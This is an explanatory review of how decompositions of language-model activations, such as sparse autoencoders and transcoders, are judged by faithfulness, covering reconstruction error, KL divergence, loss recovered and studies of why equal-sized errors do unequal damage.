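# Faithfulness to the Model as the Standard for Judging Decompositions of Network Activations

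## What a decomposition is and what it can be faithful to

Mechanistic interpretability aims to explain, in terms people can follow, how trained neural networks compute their outputs step by step. Most of the work concerns language models, which predict the next piece of a text. Their intermediate results are long lists of unlabeled numbers, so researchers rewrite the numbers as combinations of simpler parts and try to explain the model through those parts. This rewriting is called a decomposition. One can judge a decomposition by whether each part stands for a single clean concept, and also by its faithfulness, which is how much of the original model the parts preserve.

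### Activations and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. In the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the list has 768 entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, describe a layer as two additions. In simplified notation:

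x′ = x + attention(x, earlier tokens)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The attention step moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) step works on one token at a time. Each step adds its output to the token's vector, so at any depth that vector is the sum of the starting vector and every output so far. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. An activation is the vector that the network computes at one layer for one token, either the residual stream or the output of a single step.

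Inside the MLP, a matrix stretches the input into a longer vector, a nonlinear function acts on each entry, and another matrix brings the result back to the original length. Each entry of the longer vector is a neuron. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that stays recognisable across contexts, whether or not people have a name for it. Neurons would make convenient parts for an explanation if each tracked one concept, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation, given in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), is superposition, in which a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them.

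The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how two features can share a single number h. (Here and below, a feature is something the model itself represents.) Each feature is either 0 or 1, and h is the first minus the second. A positive h means the first feature is on, and a negative h means the second is. The scheme fails only when both are on, because h is then 0 and both look absent. If each feature is independently on for 1% of tokens, this happens about once in 10,000 tokens, so errors are rare when the features are rare. The rule for reading the features from h has to be nonlinear, because the best linear rule recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

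Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, though. Shi and colleagues point out that two features stored along perpendicular directions will make every neuron respond to both if those directions are at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. How polysemantic a neuron looks also depends on which of its activations one inspects. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested how well an evaluator can tell one unit's activating texts from another's. Neurons did about as well as the learned units that researchers use in their place when the test used each neuron's strongest activations, but noticeably worse when it used samples from the neuron's whole range.

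### Sparse autoencoders

If the model's features are directions in activation space that outnumber its dimensions, one can try to learn the directions from data. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network for doing so, which researchers train on the activations of a finished model. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper for an open library of SAEs on Google's Gemma 3 models, define it by an encoder and a decoder. With shortened symbols:

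f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

The activation x has n entries. The encoder matrix E and the offset b turn it into a much longer list of M numbers, and the activation function σ sets most of them to zero. The decoder multiplies each nonzero number by its own column of D, which is a direction in the original space, then adds the results and a fixed offset c to get the reconstruction x̂. The columns of D form a dictionary, and one dictionary entry together with its activation value is a latent. McDougall and colleagues prefer "latent" to "feature" because it does not imply that the learned direction corresponds to anything the model represents.

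Several choices of σ are in use. ReLU zeroes negative entries, TopK keeps the K largest entries and zeroes the rest, and JumpReLU zeroes any entry below a threshold learned separately for each latent. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained TopK SAEs with four times as many latents as the activation has entries, and let 64 be active on each token. For GPT-2's 768-entry activations, that means 3,072 latents, about 2% of which are active on each token.

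Training adjusts the matrices, offsets and thresholds to minimise a loss with two terms, which for a JumpReLU SAE is

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The term ‖f‖₀ counts the non-zero latents on a token, and its average over many tokens is called L0. The coefficient λ sets how much extra reconstruction error is acceptable in exchange for one fewer active latent. Early SAEs used the sum of the latents' magnitudes (an L1 penalty) instead of the count. As a side effect, training can lower this penalty by shrinking every latent a little, which makes the reconstruction worse.

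Both terms are necessary. Šekrst and Geld (2026) observe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that an autoencoder whose code is as large as its input can simply copy the input. An SAE's code is far larger than its input, so only the sparsity term prevents copying. They add that nothing in the loss depends on whether a person can make sense of the latents. Any readability is therefore a by-product that someone has to check for afterwards.

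### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same two equations and a different target. It takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² + λ · sparsity penalty

An SAE describes what a vector contains, whereas a transcoder replaces the step that produced the vector. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) calls the move from SAEs to transcoders a change from modelling representation to modelling computation, and admits having underrated at the time how radical it was.

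The motive was to trace cause and effect through MLP layers. Dunefsky and colleagues imagine an SAE latent for Polish surnames just before an MLP, and another latent after it. An experiment on one sentence may show that the surname latent helps to switch on the later one. Because the MLP's nonlinearities lie between the two, the experiment leaves open whether the same holds in the next sentence, or whether English surnames would have done just as well. Put transcoders in place of the MLPs and the direct contribution of latent i to a latent j in a later layer becomes a product:

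(activation of i) × (decoder direction of i · encoder direction of j)

Only the first factor changes with the input. The dot product comes from the weights, so it can be computed once and is the same for every text. Effects that travel between tokens also depend on attention, which the transcoder leaves unchanged. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent can write to the output of its own MLP layer and to the outputs of all later ones.

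*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares a transcoder with an SAE on a model built so that each MLP output is a sparse sum of known vectors. The transcoder's normalised error was 3.8 times lower, and its directions had on average 52.6% higher cosine similarity to the true ones. This test favours the transcoder, since the model computes in exactly the form that a transcoder assumes. Results on ordinary models are mixed. Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders performed as well as SAEs or better on three language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. But Shi and colleagues note that in the first Gemma Scope release, transcoders were strictly worse than SAEs on MLP outputs across six layers of a Gemma 2 model, and that differences in tuning may explain the disagreement.

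### Splicing, and two ways to compare outputs

Reconstruction error compares vectors. To learn what the error does to the model's behaviour, researchers splice the reconstruction into the model:

1. Run the original model on a large body of text and record the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token.
2. Run it again on the same text as far as the chosen layer, and feed the activation at each token through the SAE.
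3. Overwrite each activation with its reconstruction.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual on the altered vectors, and record the new probabilities.

With a transcoder, the MLP's output is the thing to overwrite, and the rest of the residual stream carries on untouched.

Two numbers summarise the damage. Cross-entropy loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. It is the quantity that language models minimise in training, and lower is better. The rise in this loss after splicing goes by several names: McDougall and colleagues call it delta LM loss, Delisle and Tan call it splice cost. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence ignores which token came next and compares the two sets of probabilities with each other. If the original model gives token v the probability p(v) and the spliced model gives it q(v), then

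KL = Σ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) )

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions agree exactly and positive otherwise.

Suppose that only three tokens, A, B and C, could come next, and that the text continues with A. With natural logarithms:

| | A | B | C | Cross-entropy | KL from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.357 | 0 |
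| First SAE spliced in | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.693 | 0.085 |
| Another SAE spliced in | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.357 | 0.069 |

The SAE in the last row leaves the cross-entropy unchanged, although it swaps the probabilities the model assigns to B and C. Only the KL divergence detects the swap. Cross-entropy can even fall after a splice if the error shifts probability towards the right token, although the output still departs from the original model's. KL is therefore the stricter measure of faithfulness, while cross-entropy has the advantage of a familiar scale.

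### Purity of concept and fidelity to the model

The earlier goal for these methods was monosemanticity, meaning that each latent should respond to only one concept. Researchers test for it by reading the texts that activate a latent, or by having a language model read them. In McDougall and colleagues' procedure, a model sees some sequences on which the latent fires and some on which it does not, and writes an explanation. A model then tries to use that explanation to pick out the firing sequences from a shuffled list. Other scores need external concept labels, a requirement that *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) aims to remove.

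Fidelity is separate from interpretability, and the two don't always improve together. On Gemma 3 1B, McDougall and colleagues found that wider SAEs and higher L0 improved fidelity but had little effect on how interpretable the latents were. Interpretability scores also don't always distinguish one method from another. When Dunefsky and colleagues blindly judged 50 latents from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, they could interpret 41 of the transcoder's and 38 of the SAE's, a difference well within chance.

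Some researchers put fidelity first because an explanation is meant to describe the model that people actually use. An explanation built from a transcoder's latents directly describes only the transcoder. Šekrst and Geld argue that it holds for the original model only if the transcoder is faithful to that model. They compare this to biology, where researchers apply results from a laboratory organism to another species by assuming that the two are similar, an assumption they seldom test. If the transcoder is a poor copy, the explanation may be false of the original model even when every latent is clean.

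Olah similarly sorts complaints about SAEs and transcoders into failures of faithfulness and failures of simplicity. A faithful but clumsy decomposition makes the reader work harder to reach true conclusions, while an unfaithful one undermines the reason for looking inside the model. Olah labels the note preliminary and its claims low-confidence, and the argument is stronger for transcoders than for SAEs. In Olah's view, an SAE whose latents are monosemantic and account for the activations may be an awkward basis for understanding the computation, but it will not mislead anyone about what the activations contain. Even if faithfulness comes first, it is not sufficient, since an exact copy of the model that nobody can understand does not explain it.

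### Activations, outputs, mechanism

"Faithful" can mean agreement at three different places.

A decomposition can match the activations, meaning that its reconstruction is close to the original vector. Reconstruction error measures how close, and is usually divided by the variance of the activations to give the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU).

A decomposition can be behaviourally faithful, meaning that the model makes nearly the same predictions when the decomposition's reconstruction replaces the original activations. The rise in cross-entropy and the KL divergence both measure this.

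A decomposition can also be faithful to the mechanism, the steps by which the model gets from input to output. Mechanistic faithfulness is harder to establish because two procedures can give the same answers by different steps, as different sorting algorithms do. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their replacement model "may use different mechanisms", and they test for this by changing something inside the original model and checking whether it reacts as the decomposition predicts. Šekrst and Geld describe a well-known case in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, answers Austin. A graph built from transcoder latents shows a "Texas" latent active along the way. When researchers suppressed that latent and put one for California in its place, the original model answered Sacramento. If the graph had misdescribed the mechanism, the effect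 it predicted would probably not have appeared.

Agreement at one of these places does not guarantee agreement at the next. A perfect reconstruction of an activation would leave the outputs unchanged, but real reconstructions are never perfect, and a method that reconstructs activations better can match the outputs worse. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders on Gemma 3 4B with a much cruder substitute, which kept only the MLP's most active neurons, set the rest to zero, and corrected the result with a single trained linear map. The transcoders did clearly better on FVU, but the pruned neurons did better on KL divergence. The KL result is less surprising given that the linear map was trained partly on KL divergence, an advantage over any transcoder trained on reconstruction error alone.

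To compare mechanisms, Shabalin and Piotrowski used the Jacobian, which records how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. In late layers the pruned neurons, this time without any trained correction, matched the original MLP's Jacobian at least as well as the full transcoder did.

A decomposition can also match a model's outputs while misrepresenting its mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model in which such transcoders reproduce the behaviour but replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps. Shi and colleagues therefore treat "functional substitution" and "mechanistic faithfulness" as separate claims that need separate evidence. Mechanistic faithfulness also takes more work to test. Measuring reconstruction error requires only stored activations and the SAE, and measuring output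 agreement requires further runs of the model. Testing a mechanism requires making a specific prediction about the effect of an intervention and then carrying out that intervention.

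## Reconstruction error, and why errors of equal size do unequal damage

Reconstruction error takes less compute than any other fidelity measure and is usually the first that researchers report for a new SAE. Reconstruction metrics also separated different SAEs more clearly than any other metric did in an audit of SAE benchmarks cited by Shi and colleagues. But the size of an error is a poor guide to the harm it does. The later layers of a model depend heavily on some directions in activation space and hardly at all on others, while squared distance weights every direction equally.

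### Mean squared error, explained variance and FVU

The mean squared error (MSE) is the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² averaged over many tokens. Some code also divides by the number of entries in x, so two reported MSEs for the same GPT-2 small SAE can differ by a factor of 768.

MSE also depends on how long the activation vectors are, and their length changes from layer to layer. To compare layers or models, researchers divide by how much the activations vary:

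FVU = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − m‖²

Here m is the mean activation, and both sums run over the same tokens. Explained variance is 1 − FVU. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) calls it R², and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls it the fraction of variance explained.

Three activations with two entries each are enough to work it out by hand. Their mean is (4, 2).

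| Activation | Reconstruction | Squared error | Squared distance from the mean | Squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (2, 1) | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| (4, 2) | (4, 2) | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| (6, 4) | (5, 4) | 1 | 8 | 52 |
| Sum | | 2 | 16 | 76 |

The MSE is 2/3, the FVU is 2/16 = 0.125, and the explained variance is 87.5%. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction. A decomposition that returned the mean for every token would have an FVU of 1, and a worse one would have an FVU above 1.

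The last column shows why the mean belongs in the formula. Dividing by the squared norms would give 2/76, or 2.6%, which could be reported as the SAE capturing 97.4% of the activations. By the same measure, a decomposition that always returned (4, 2) would capture 79% of them, even though it would carry no information about any token.

A few extreme activations can also dominate both sums. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor et al., 2024) reports that in GPT-2 small, the first token of each text has a layer-6 activation with a norm (length) of around 3,000. In a text of 1,024 tokens, the square of that norm would equal the sum of the other 1,023 squared norms if each of those activations had a norm of about 94. An SAE can therefore gain much of its explained variance from the first token alone, so its score can depend heavily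 on whether the evaluation includes that token.

### Values for recent open SAEs

Current SAEs reconstruct activations with substantial error. For the open SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, a fitted curve that Shi and colleagues quote gives a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of about 0.31 at a dictionary size of 16,384. The FVU falls only slowly as the dictionary widens.

He et al. trained SAEs on every layer of Qwen3-1.7B, a small instruction-tuned model from Alibaba, at three sites: the residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output. The dictionaries had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, with a target L0 of 80 or 160. Explained variance was substantial at nearly every layer and site. The exception was the attention output of layer 2, where the larger dictionary did much worse, perhaps because it split the features at that layer too finely.

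Doubling L0 from 80 to 160 hardly changed the explained variance averaged over layers, but it reduced the damage to the model's predictions after splicing. The 80 additional latents therefore restored something that mattered to the output but accounted for very little of the variance.

On the larger Qwen3-4B, the two measures even ranked the sites differently. SAEs on attention outputs had high explained variance and SAEs on the MLP outputs of middle layers had notably lower values, yet splicing in the attention SAEs hurt the model's predictions more. This may be partly because a model can depend more on one kind of output than on another. Whatever the cause, higher explained variance at one site does not mean the SAE there does less damage.

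### How squared error weighs directions

A toy model with two-entry activations shows how this can happen. Suppose the output depends only on the second entry, and is "yes" if that entry is above 0.5 and "no" otherwise. The activation is (10, 1), so the output is "yes".

One SAE reconstructs the activation (10, 1) as (10, 0). The squared error is 1, about 1% of the activation's squared norm of 101, but the answer changes to "no". Another SAE returns (9, 1), which also has a squared error of 1, and the answer does not change.

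Averaging over more data does not help. Suppose the activations are (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1), whose mean is (0, 0). An SAE that sets the second entry to zero has an FVU of 4/404, so it explains 99% of the variance, but it makes the model answer "no" every time, which is wrong for half of the inputs. An SAE that reduces the magnitude of the first entry from 10 to 9 has the same FVU and changes no answers.

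Training can favour the harmful SAE. Suppose the dictionary has a separate latent for each of the two entries, and each active latent adds λ = 5 to the loss. The latent for the first entry lowers the squared error by 100, so using it reduces the loss. The latent for the second entry lowers the squared error by only 1, so the loss is smaller without it. In general, leaving out a direction raises an SAE's average squared error by the variance along that direction, whatever the model uses the direction for. A larger dictionary could remove the error here by giving each of the four activations its own latent, but the latents would then no longer separate the two entries.

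For small errors there is a formula for the damage. Let e = x̂ − x be the error, and p the model's probabilities for the next token. Let J be the Jacobian of the logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities, with respect to the activation. Then

KL ≈ ½ eᵀFe, where F = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

The reconstruction error, eᵀe, is the same expression without the matrix F and the factor of ½. F describes how sensitive the output is to each direction. If the output were equally sensitive to all directions, reconstruction error would predict the damage exactly, up to a constant factor. In the toy example, the output is sensitive only to the second entry, but almost all of the variance is in the first.

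### Gurnee's comparison with random errors

*SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological* (Gurnee, March 2024) compares the damage from SAE errors with the damage from random errors of the same size. The post uses SAEs that Joseph Bloom trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, with 32 latents for each of the stream's 768 entries. Gurnee replaced the activations on 2 million tokens with various substitutes, one layer at a time, and measured the KL divergence of the resulting predictions from the original model's.

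| Substitute for the activation x | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| SAE reconstruction | high |
| SAE reconstruction, stretched to the norm of x | slightly higher |
| Random vector at the same distance from x as the reconstruction | much lower |
| Random vector at the same angle to x as the reconstruction | about the same as at equal distance |
| x itself, shrunk to the norm of the reconstruction | almost zero |

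The reconstructions produced 2.2 to 4.5 times the KL divergence of random vectors at the same distance from the original activations, depending on the layer. They raised cross-entropy loss by 2 to 4 times as much as the random vectors did. For SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7. Gurnee had expected it to be smaller there, because replacing the residual stream replaces the summed output of all earlier layers.

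The harm came from the direction of the error, not from the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes. Shrinking the original activation by the same amount did almost nothing, as the last row of the table shows.

Gurnee also checked whether the gap came from errors adding up across tokens, since SAE errors at neighbouring tokens may resemble one another and random errors don't. When only a single token's activation was replaced, the gap at that token was still above a factor of 2 in every layer. The gap varied between tokens. When Gurnee drew 500 random vectors for each of several tokens, many SAE reconstructions did about as much damage as the average random vector, but many did far more. Rare tokens were no more likely than common ones to have a large gap.

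Gurnee took the results as evidence that SAEs make systematic errors, and concluded that reducing reconstruction error further might not make them more faithful. Gurnee lists several possible causes, including features that are active too often for a sparsity penalty to preserve, features that no single direction can represent, and too little training. Gurnee also acknowledges that the random baseline might be at fault. For example, activations with 1,000 entries might vary in only 500 dimensions, and the model might mostly ignore the other 500. About half of a random error's squared length would then lie in dimensions where it has little effect.

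The formula above gives a twofold gap for that example. To explain the whole measured gap this way, the model would have to be sensitive to between about 22% of the dimensions (for a ratio of 4.5) and about 45% (for a ratio of 2.2). This calculation is rough because it treats the sensitive dimensions as equally sensitive and assumes that the SAE's errors lie entirely within them.

The difference in harm between SAE errors and random errors of the same size could even be a good sign. If an SAE has found directions that later layers use, a slightly wrong value on one latent moves the activation along one of those directions, while a random error spreads over hundreds of directions and changes each very little. An SAE with the right dictionary but imprecise latent values would therefore also do more harm than random noise. This probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because it predicts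 that SAE errors should be unusually harmful on nearly every token, and on many tokens they weren't.

### Replies with more realistic perturbations

Gurnee's random vectors were isotropic, meaning that every direction was equally likely. But real activations vary a great deal along some directions and very little along others.

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, perturbed early-layer activations of GPT-2 small in isotropic directions and in random directions that matched the mean and covariance of real activations. The output was much less sensitive to the isotropic perturbations, which makes them a poor baseline.

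Their experiments also show where the small-error formula stops being useful. Rotating a real activation by up to about 40 degrees in a random direction barely changes the output. The KL divergence climbs beyond this plateau. Artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution have no such plateau, possibly because a network in superposition has to suppress small amounts of interference between the features in real activations, and so suppresses small random errors as well.

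Heimersheim and Mendel also reported that the plateau ends sooner in the direction of another real activation than in a covariance-matched random direction. Heimersheim later lost some confidence in that result because Lee and Heimersheim had found a flaw in the baseline (*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, 2024). Moving from an activation x towards a target t means adding a multiple of t − x, which partly erases x, and that erasure is harmful in itself. An SAE's error need not contain −x, so the comparison was unfair.

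Lee and Heimersheim therefore used the difference between two other vectors, t₁ − t₂, which leaves x out. In one version, t₁ and t₂ were real activations from unrelated texts, and in another they were random vectors with matching covariance. If activations are sums of feature directions, the difference between two real ones is a mixture of features, some with negative signs. The two versions had almost the same effect on the output.

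Lee and Heimersheim repeated Gurnee's experiment with these baselines on several families of SAEs. SAE reconstructions again changed the predictions far more than isotropic noise of the same length did, but most of the gap closed against the new baselines. At layer 6, the KL divergence of SAE reconstructions nearly equalled that of the covariance-matched baseline, for SAEs across a range of L0 values. The agreement was looser at other layers, and they don't explain the variation. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes the effect as disappearing with the new baseline, which is fair for layer 6 but somewhat too strong for the other layers.

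The measurement still holds, but it is much weaker evidence that the errors are pathological, because an SAE's error does about as much damage as an error of the same length along directions in which activations normally vary. This is still a modest achievement, since it means that training SAEs on reconstruction error does not, on average, keep their errors away from the directions that matter to the output. The evidence comes from one small model and mostly from averages over tokens, which can hide the large differences that Gurnee saw between individual tokens.

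Gurnee recommended that SAE evaluations report the KL divergence caused by the reconstruction beside that caused by a random vector at the same distance from the original activation. This comparison is useful only if the random perturbation resembles a real difference between activations, because almost any structured error looks bad beside isotropic noise.

### Training on the output instead

An SAE can put its errors where they do less harm if the training loss includes the effect on the output. Braun and colleagues trained SAEs end to end: they spliced the reconstruction into GPT-2 small, ran the remaining layers, and adjusted the SAE to minimise

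loss = KL divergence between the original and spliced outputs + sparsity penalty

The model's weights stayed fixed. This loss does not require x̂ to resemble x. In the toy example above, an end-to-end SAE could return (0, 1) for (10, 1) and the model would still give the right answer, even though the error is 99% of the squared norm. A second variant adds the squared error at every later layer to the loss, to keep the spliced model's later activations close to the original ones. Braun and colleagues call an ordinary SAE, trained only to reconstruct its own layer, a local SAE.

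The following SAEs from layer 6 do similar damage to the model's predictions. GPT-2 small's own cross-entropy on the same data is 3.139.

| Training | L0 | Latents in use | Rise in cross-entropy | Norm of reconstruction ÷ norm of activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 | 0.92 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 | 0.31 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 | 0.56 |

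Both end-to-end SAEs needed far fewer active latents per token than the local SAE for about the same rise in cross-entropy. At equal L0, their rise in cross-entropy was less than 45% of the local SAE's. Neither a larger dictionary nor twice as much training data noticeably improved the local SAEs' trade-off between L0 and loss. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as local training.

The last column, which excludes the first token of each text, roughly indicates how poor the reconstructions are as vectors. A reconstruction that pointed exactly along x with 31% of its length would already have a squared error of 48% of the squared norm, and the end-to-end SAE also gets the direction wrong. The shrinkage does little damage because each later step first rescales the residual stream to a standard size. It still does some damage because later layers add their outputs at the usual scale,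 so they outweigh the shrunken reconstruction.

Lee and Heimersheim also examined these SAEs. When they moved an activation along an end-to-end SAE's error direction, the KL divergence stayed low up to a distance of about 50, then rose sharply. For comparison, two unrelated activations at that layer are about 82 apart. Moving along a local SAE's error direction instead had much the same effect as the covariance-matched baseline. Training with the end-to-end loss had thus produced errors in directions where even large changes, up to a limit, have little effect on the model's output.

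When Lee and Heimersheim pushed activations along the directions of individual latents, those from the purely end-to-end SAE affected the output least of the three kinds of SAE, though one might expect them to affect it more. They suspect that its latents are more isotropic, and they warn that matching the SAEs on L0 may not be a fair comparison.

The clearest case of variance without effect comes from layer 10. Braun and colleagues plotted the latents of a local SAE and of an SAE trained end to end with the later-layer term on the same two-dimensional map, which places similar directions close together. One region held 593 latents from the local SAE and 2 from the end-to-end SAE. These latents had no common theme in meaning, but they all pointed partly away from the direction along which the layer's activations vary most.

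That direction is almost exactly the direction of the huge first-token activations. To find out whether it matters at other tokens, Braun and colleagues replaced only the component along it with the component from a random token in another text:

x ← x − Px + Px′

Here P projects a vector onto the direction, and x′ is the activation from the other text. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.01, the lowest among the 30 directions of greatest variance. So after the first token, the exact value along the highest-variance direction makes almost no difference to the model's predictions. The local SAE still reproduced that value faithfully. But in the end-to-end SAE, the correlation between the original and reconstructed values was 0.996 at the first token, where the outliers along this direction occur, and 0.262 at later tokens.

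A decomposition that reconstructs activations poorly can therefore be better by one standard and worse by another. With the purely end-to-end SAE, the activations in all later layers differed much more from the original ones than with the local SAE, and retraining from a different random start produced quite different latents. Many dictionaries can evidently give the same outputs through different later-layer activations. The later-layer term, which was meant to prevent this, brought the later activations about as close to the original ones as the local SAE did, and two training runs then learned similar latents.

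### A small component with a large effect

A low-variance component can also have a large effect. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) measured an example in Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their method, the Jacobian lens, builds a set of directions from the model's sensitivity instead of from the variance of its activations. At a given layer, they computed how a small change in the activation at one token alters the final-layer activations at that token and all later ones, then averaged over a thousand texts. They combined this average, a Jacobian matrix, with the matrix that turns final activations into scores for words, which gave one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving an activation along the direction for "soccer", for example, makes the model more disposed to say "soccer" at some point.

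The vector for each concept was the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about" the concept, minus the average of that activation over 100 other concepts. Each vector was then split into its best approximation by a sum of 16 Jacobian-lens directions with positive weights, and a remainder. The approximation held a median of only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance.

To see which part mattered, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and then name it. Before the model answered, they swapped the component for its chosen item with the component for another item in the same category that had not been among its ten most likely answers. A swap counted as a success if the new item became one of the five most likely answers.

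| What they swapped | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Pure Jacobian-lens directions | 88% |
| Lens part of the concept vectors (6 to 7% of variance) | 59% |
| Remainder (about 93% of variance) | 5% |

Gurnee and colleagues rescaled all the changes to the same length, so the test compares errors of equal size rather than the two parts as they occur in the model, where the remainder is almost four times as long as the lens part. Other results suggest that this difference in length does not decide the outcome. When they injected the remainder into the model and asked whether it noticed an implanted thought, the model seldom named the concept, even at strengths several times larger than those that worked for the lens part. When they repeated the remainder swap while holding the activation's coordinates along the relevant lens directions at their original values, the 5% fell to zero. The remainder's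 small effect had come from later layers rebuilding the lens part out of it.

This result is partly built into the method, since directions chosen for their effect on which words the model outputs should do well in a test of which word it outputs. With the lens components suppressed, the remainder still let the model parse its input and write fluently, but the model did poorly at more complex internal reasoning. The damage an error does therefore depends on the behaviour measured, and a decomposition that is adequate for studying grammar may not be adequate for studying what the model can report.

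Shi and colleagues add that the experiments used proprietary models, that the developer published the results itself, and that they know of no replication. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside assessment, accepts that the method finds something significant inside models but cautions against reading too much into after-the-fact analysis.

If the numbers are right, a decomposition could reproduce the remainder of these concept vectors perfectly, lose the lens part that lets the model name the concept, and show an error of only 6 to 7%. It is unknown whether actual SAEs do this. Gurnee and colleagues compared the lens directions with SAE dictionary directions and found that a small fraction of latents line up with them, but as Shi and colleagues point out, that comparison does not test whether an SAE's reconstruction keeps the lens part of an activation.

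## Loss recovered when reconstructions replace activations

Splicing reconstructions into the model directly measures how much they damage its predictions. But a rise of 0.3 in cross-entropy is hard to judge by itself, because it could mean losing most of what the activation contributes to the predictions or very little of it. The loss recovered score compares this rise with the damage from removing the activation altogether.

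### The formula and its baselines

loss recovered = (ablated loss − spliced loss) / (ablated loss − clean loss)

The clean and spliced losses come from forward passes through the original and spliced models. The ablated loss comes from a third pass over the same text, with the activation at the same site replaced by a fixed vector that carries no information about the token.

A score of 100% means that splicing in the reconstruction leaves the loss unchanged, and 0% means that it raises the loss as much as the fixed vector does. The score is negative if the reconstruction raises the loss more than the fixed vector does, and above 100% if splicing lowers the loss. Since the clean and ablated passes don't involve the SAE, their losses can be measured once and reused for every SAE at that site.

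The fixed vector can be all zeros (zero ablation) or the mean activation (mean ablation). *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of SAE evaluations, uses zeros, as does Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*. Shi and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues argue for the mean, and that scores with different baselines need separate interpretation. Suppose that the clean loss is 3.0 and the spliced loss is 3.3:

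| Baseline | Ablated loss | Calculation | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 12.0 | 8.7 / 9.0 | 96.7% |
| Mean ablation | 7.0 | 3.7 / 4.0 | 92.5% |

The SAE and the rise in loss it causes are the same in both rows. To score 96.7% against the mean baseline, the SAE would have to raise the loss by only 0.13 instead of 0.3.

Zero ablation tends to be a more lenient baseline than mean ablation because later layers may never have received a zero vector in training. An ablated loss of 12.0 in GPT-2, for example, would be worse than the loss of about 10.8 from giving equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. Part of the denominator would then reflect the effect of an unfamiliar input rather than the information that the activation carried. Mean ablation usually raises the loss less because the mean activation keeps whatever all tokens have in common.

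*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a research log from February 2026, uses a different scale with no ablation at all:

score = 2 − spliced loss / clean loss

The SAE in the example would score 90% on it. The log warns readers not to compare its values with ordinary loss recovered.

Even with one kind of ablation, the denominator changes from site to site. Zeroing the residual stream removes everything the model has computed about a token up to that layer, whereas zeroing one attention output removes a single term from the sum. If ablating an attention output raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.5, the same rise of 0.3 after splicing would score 40%. A low score at an attention site therefore does not by itself show that the SAE there is worse.

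When loss recovered is close to 100%, small differences in the score can mean large differences in damage. Mendoza-Smith tested SAEs in which most decoder entries are fixed at zero. On Qwen2.5-3B, the most compressed version had 293 times fewer learned decoder values than a standard SAE, and its loss recovered was 84% of the standard SAE's. If the standard SAE recovered 95%, for example, the compressed one would recover about 80%, leaving four times as much damage (20% of the damage from ablation instead of 5%).

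### Raw loss, KL divergence and top-token agreement

The simplest alternative is to report the rise in loss itself. This avoids the choice of baseline and is easy to interpret, since a rise of 0.3 means that the geometric mean probability of the correct token falls by 26%. But the rise alone doesn't show how serious the error is relative to ablating the activations. A rise of 0.3 is minor if ablation raises the loss by 9, but serious if ablation raises it by only 0.5.

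Although the raw rise and loss recovered both depend only on the probability of the true next token, the raw rise is closely related to KL divergence. If the text is sampled from the original model's probabilities, the expected rise in loss at each token is exactly the KL divergence, so splicing cannot lower the loss on average. Human writers do not choose words according to the model's probabilities, so on their text the rise can be smaller than the KL divergence or even negative.

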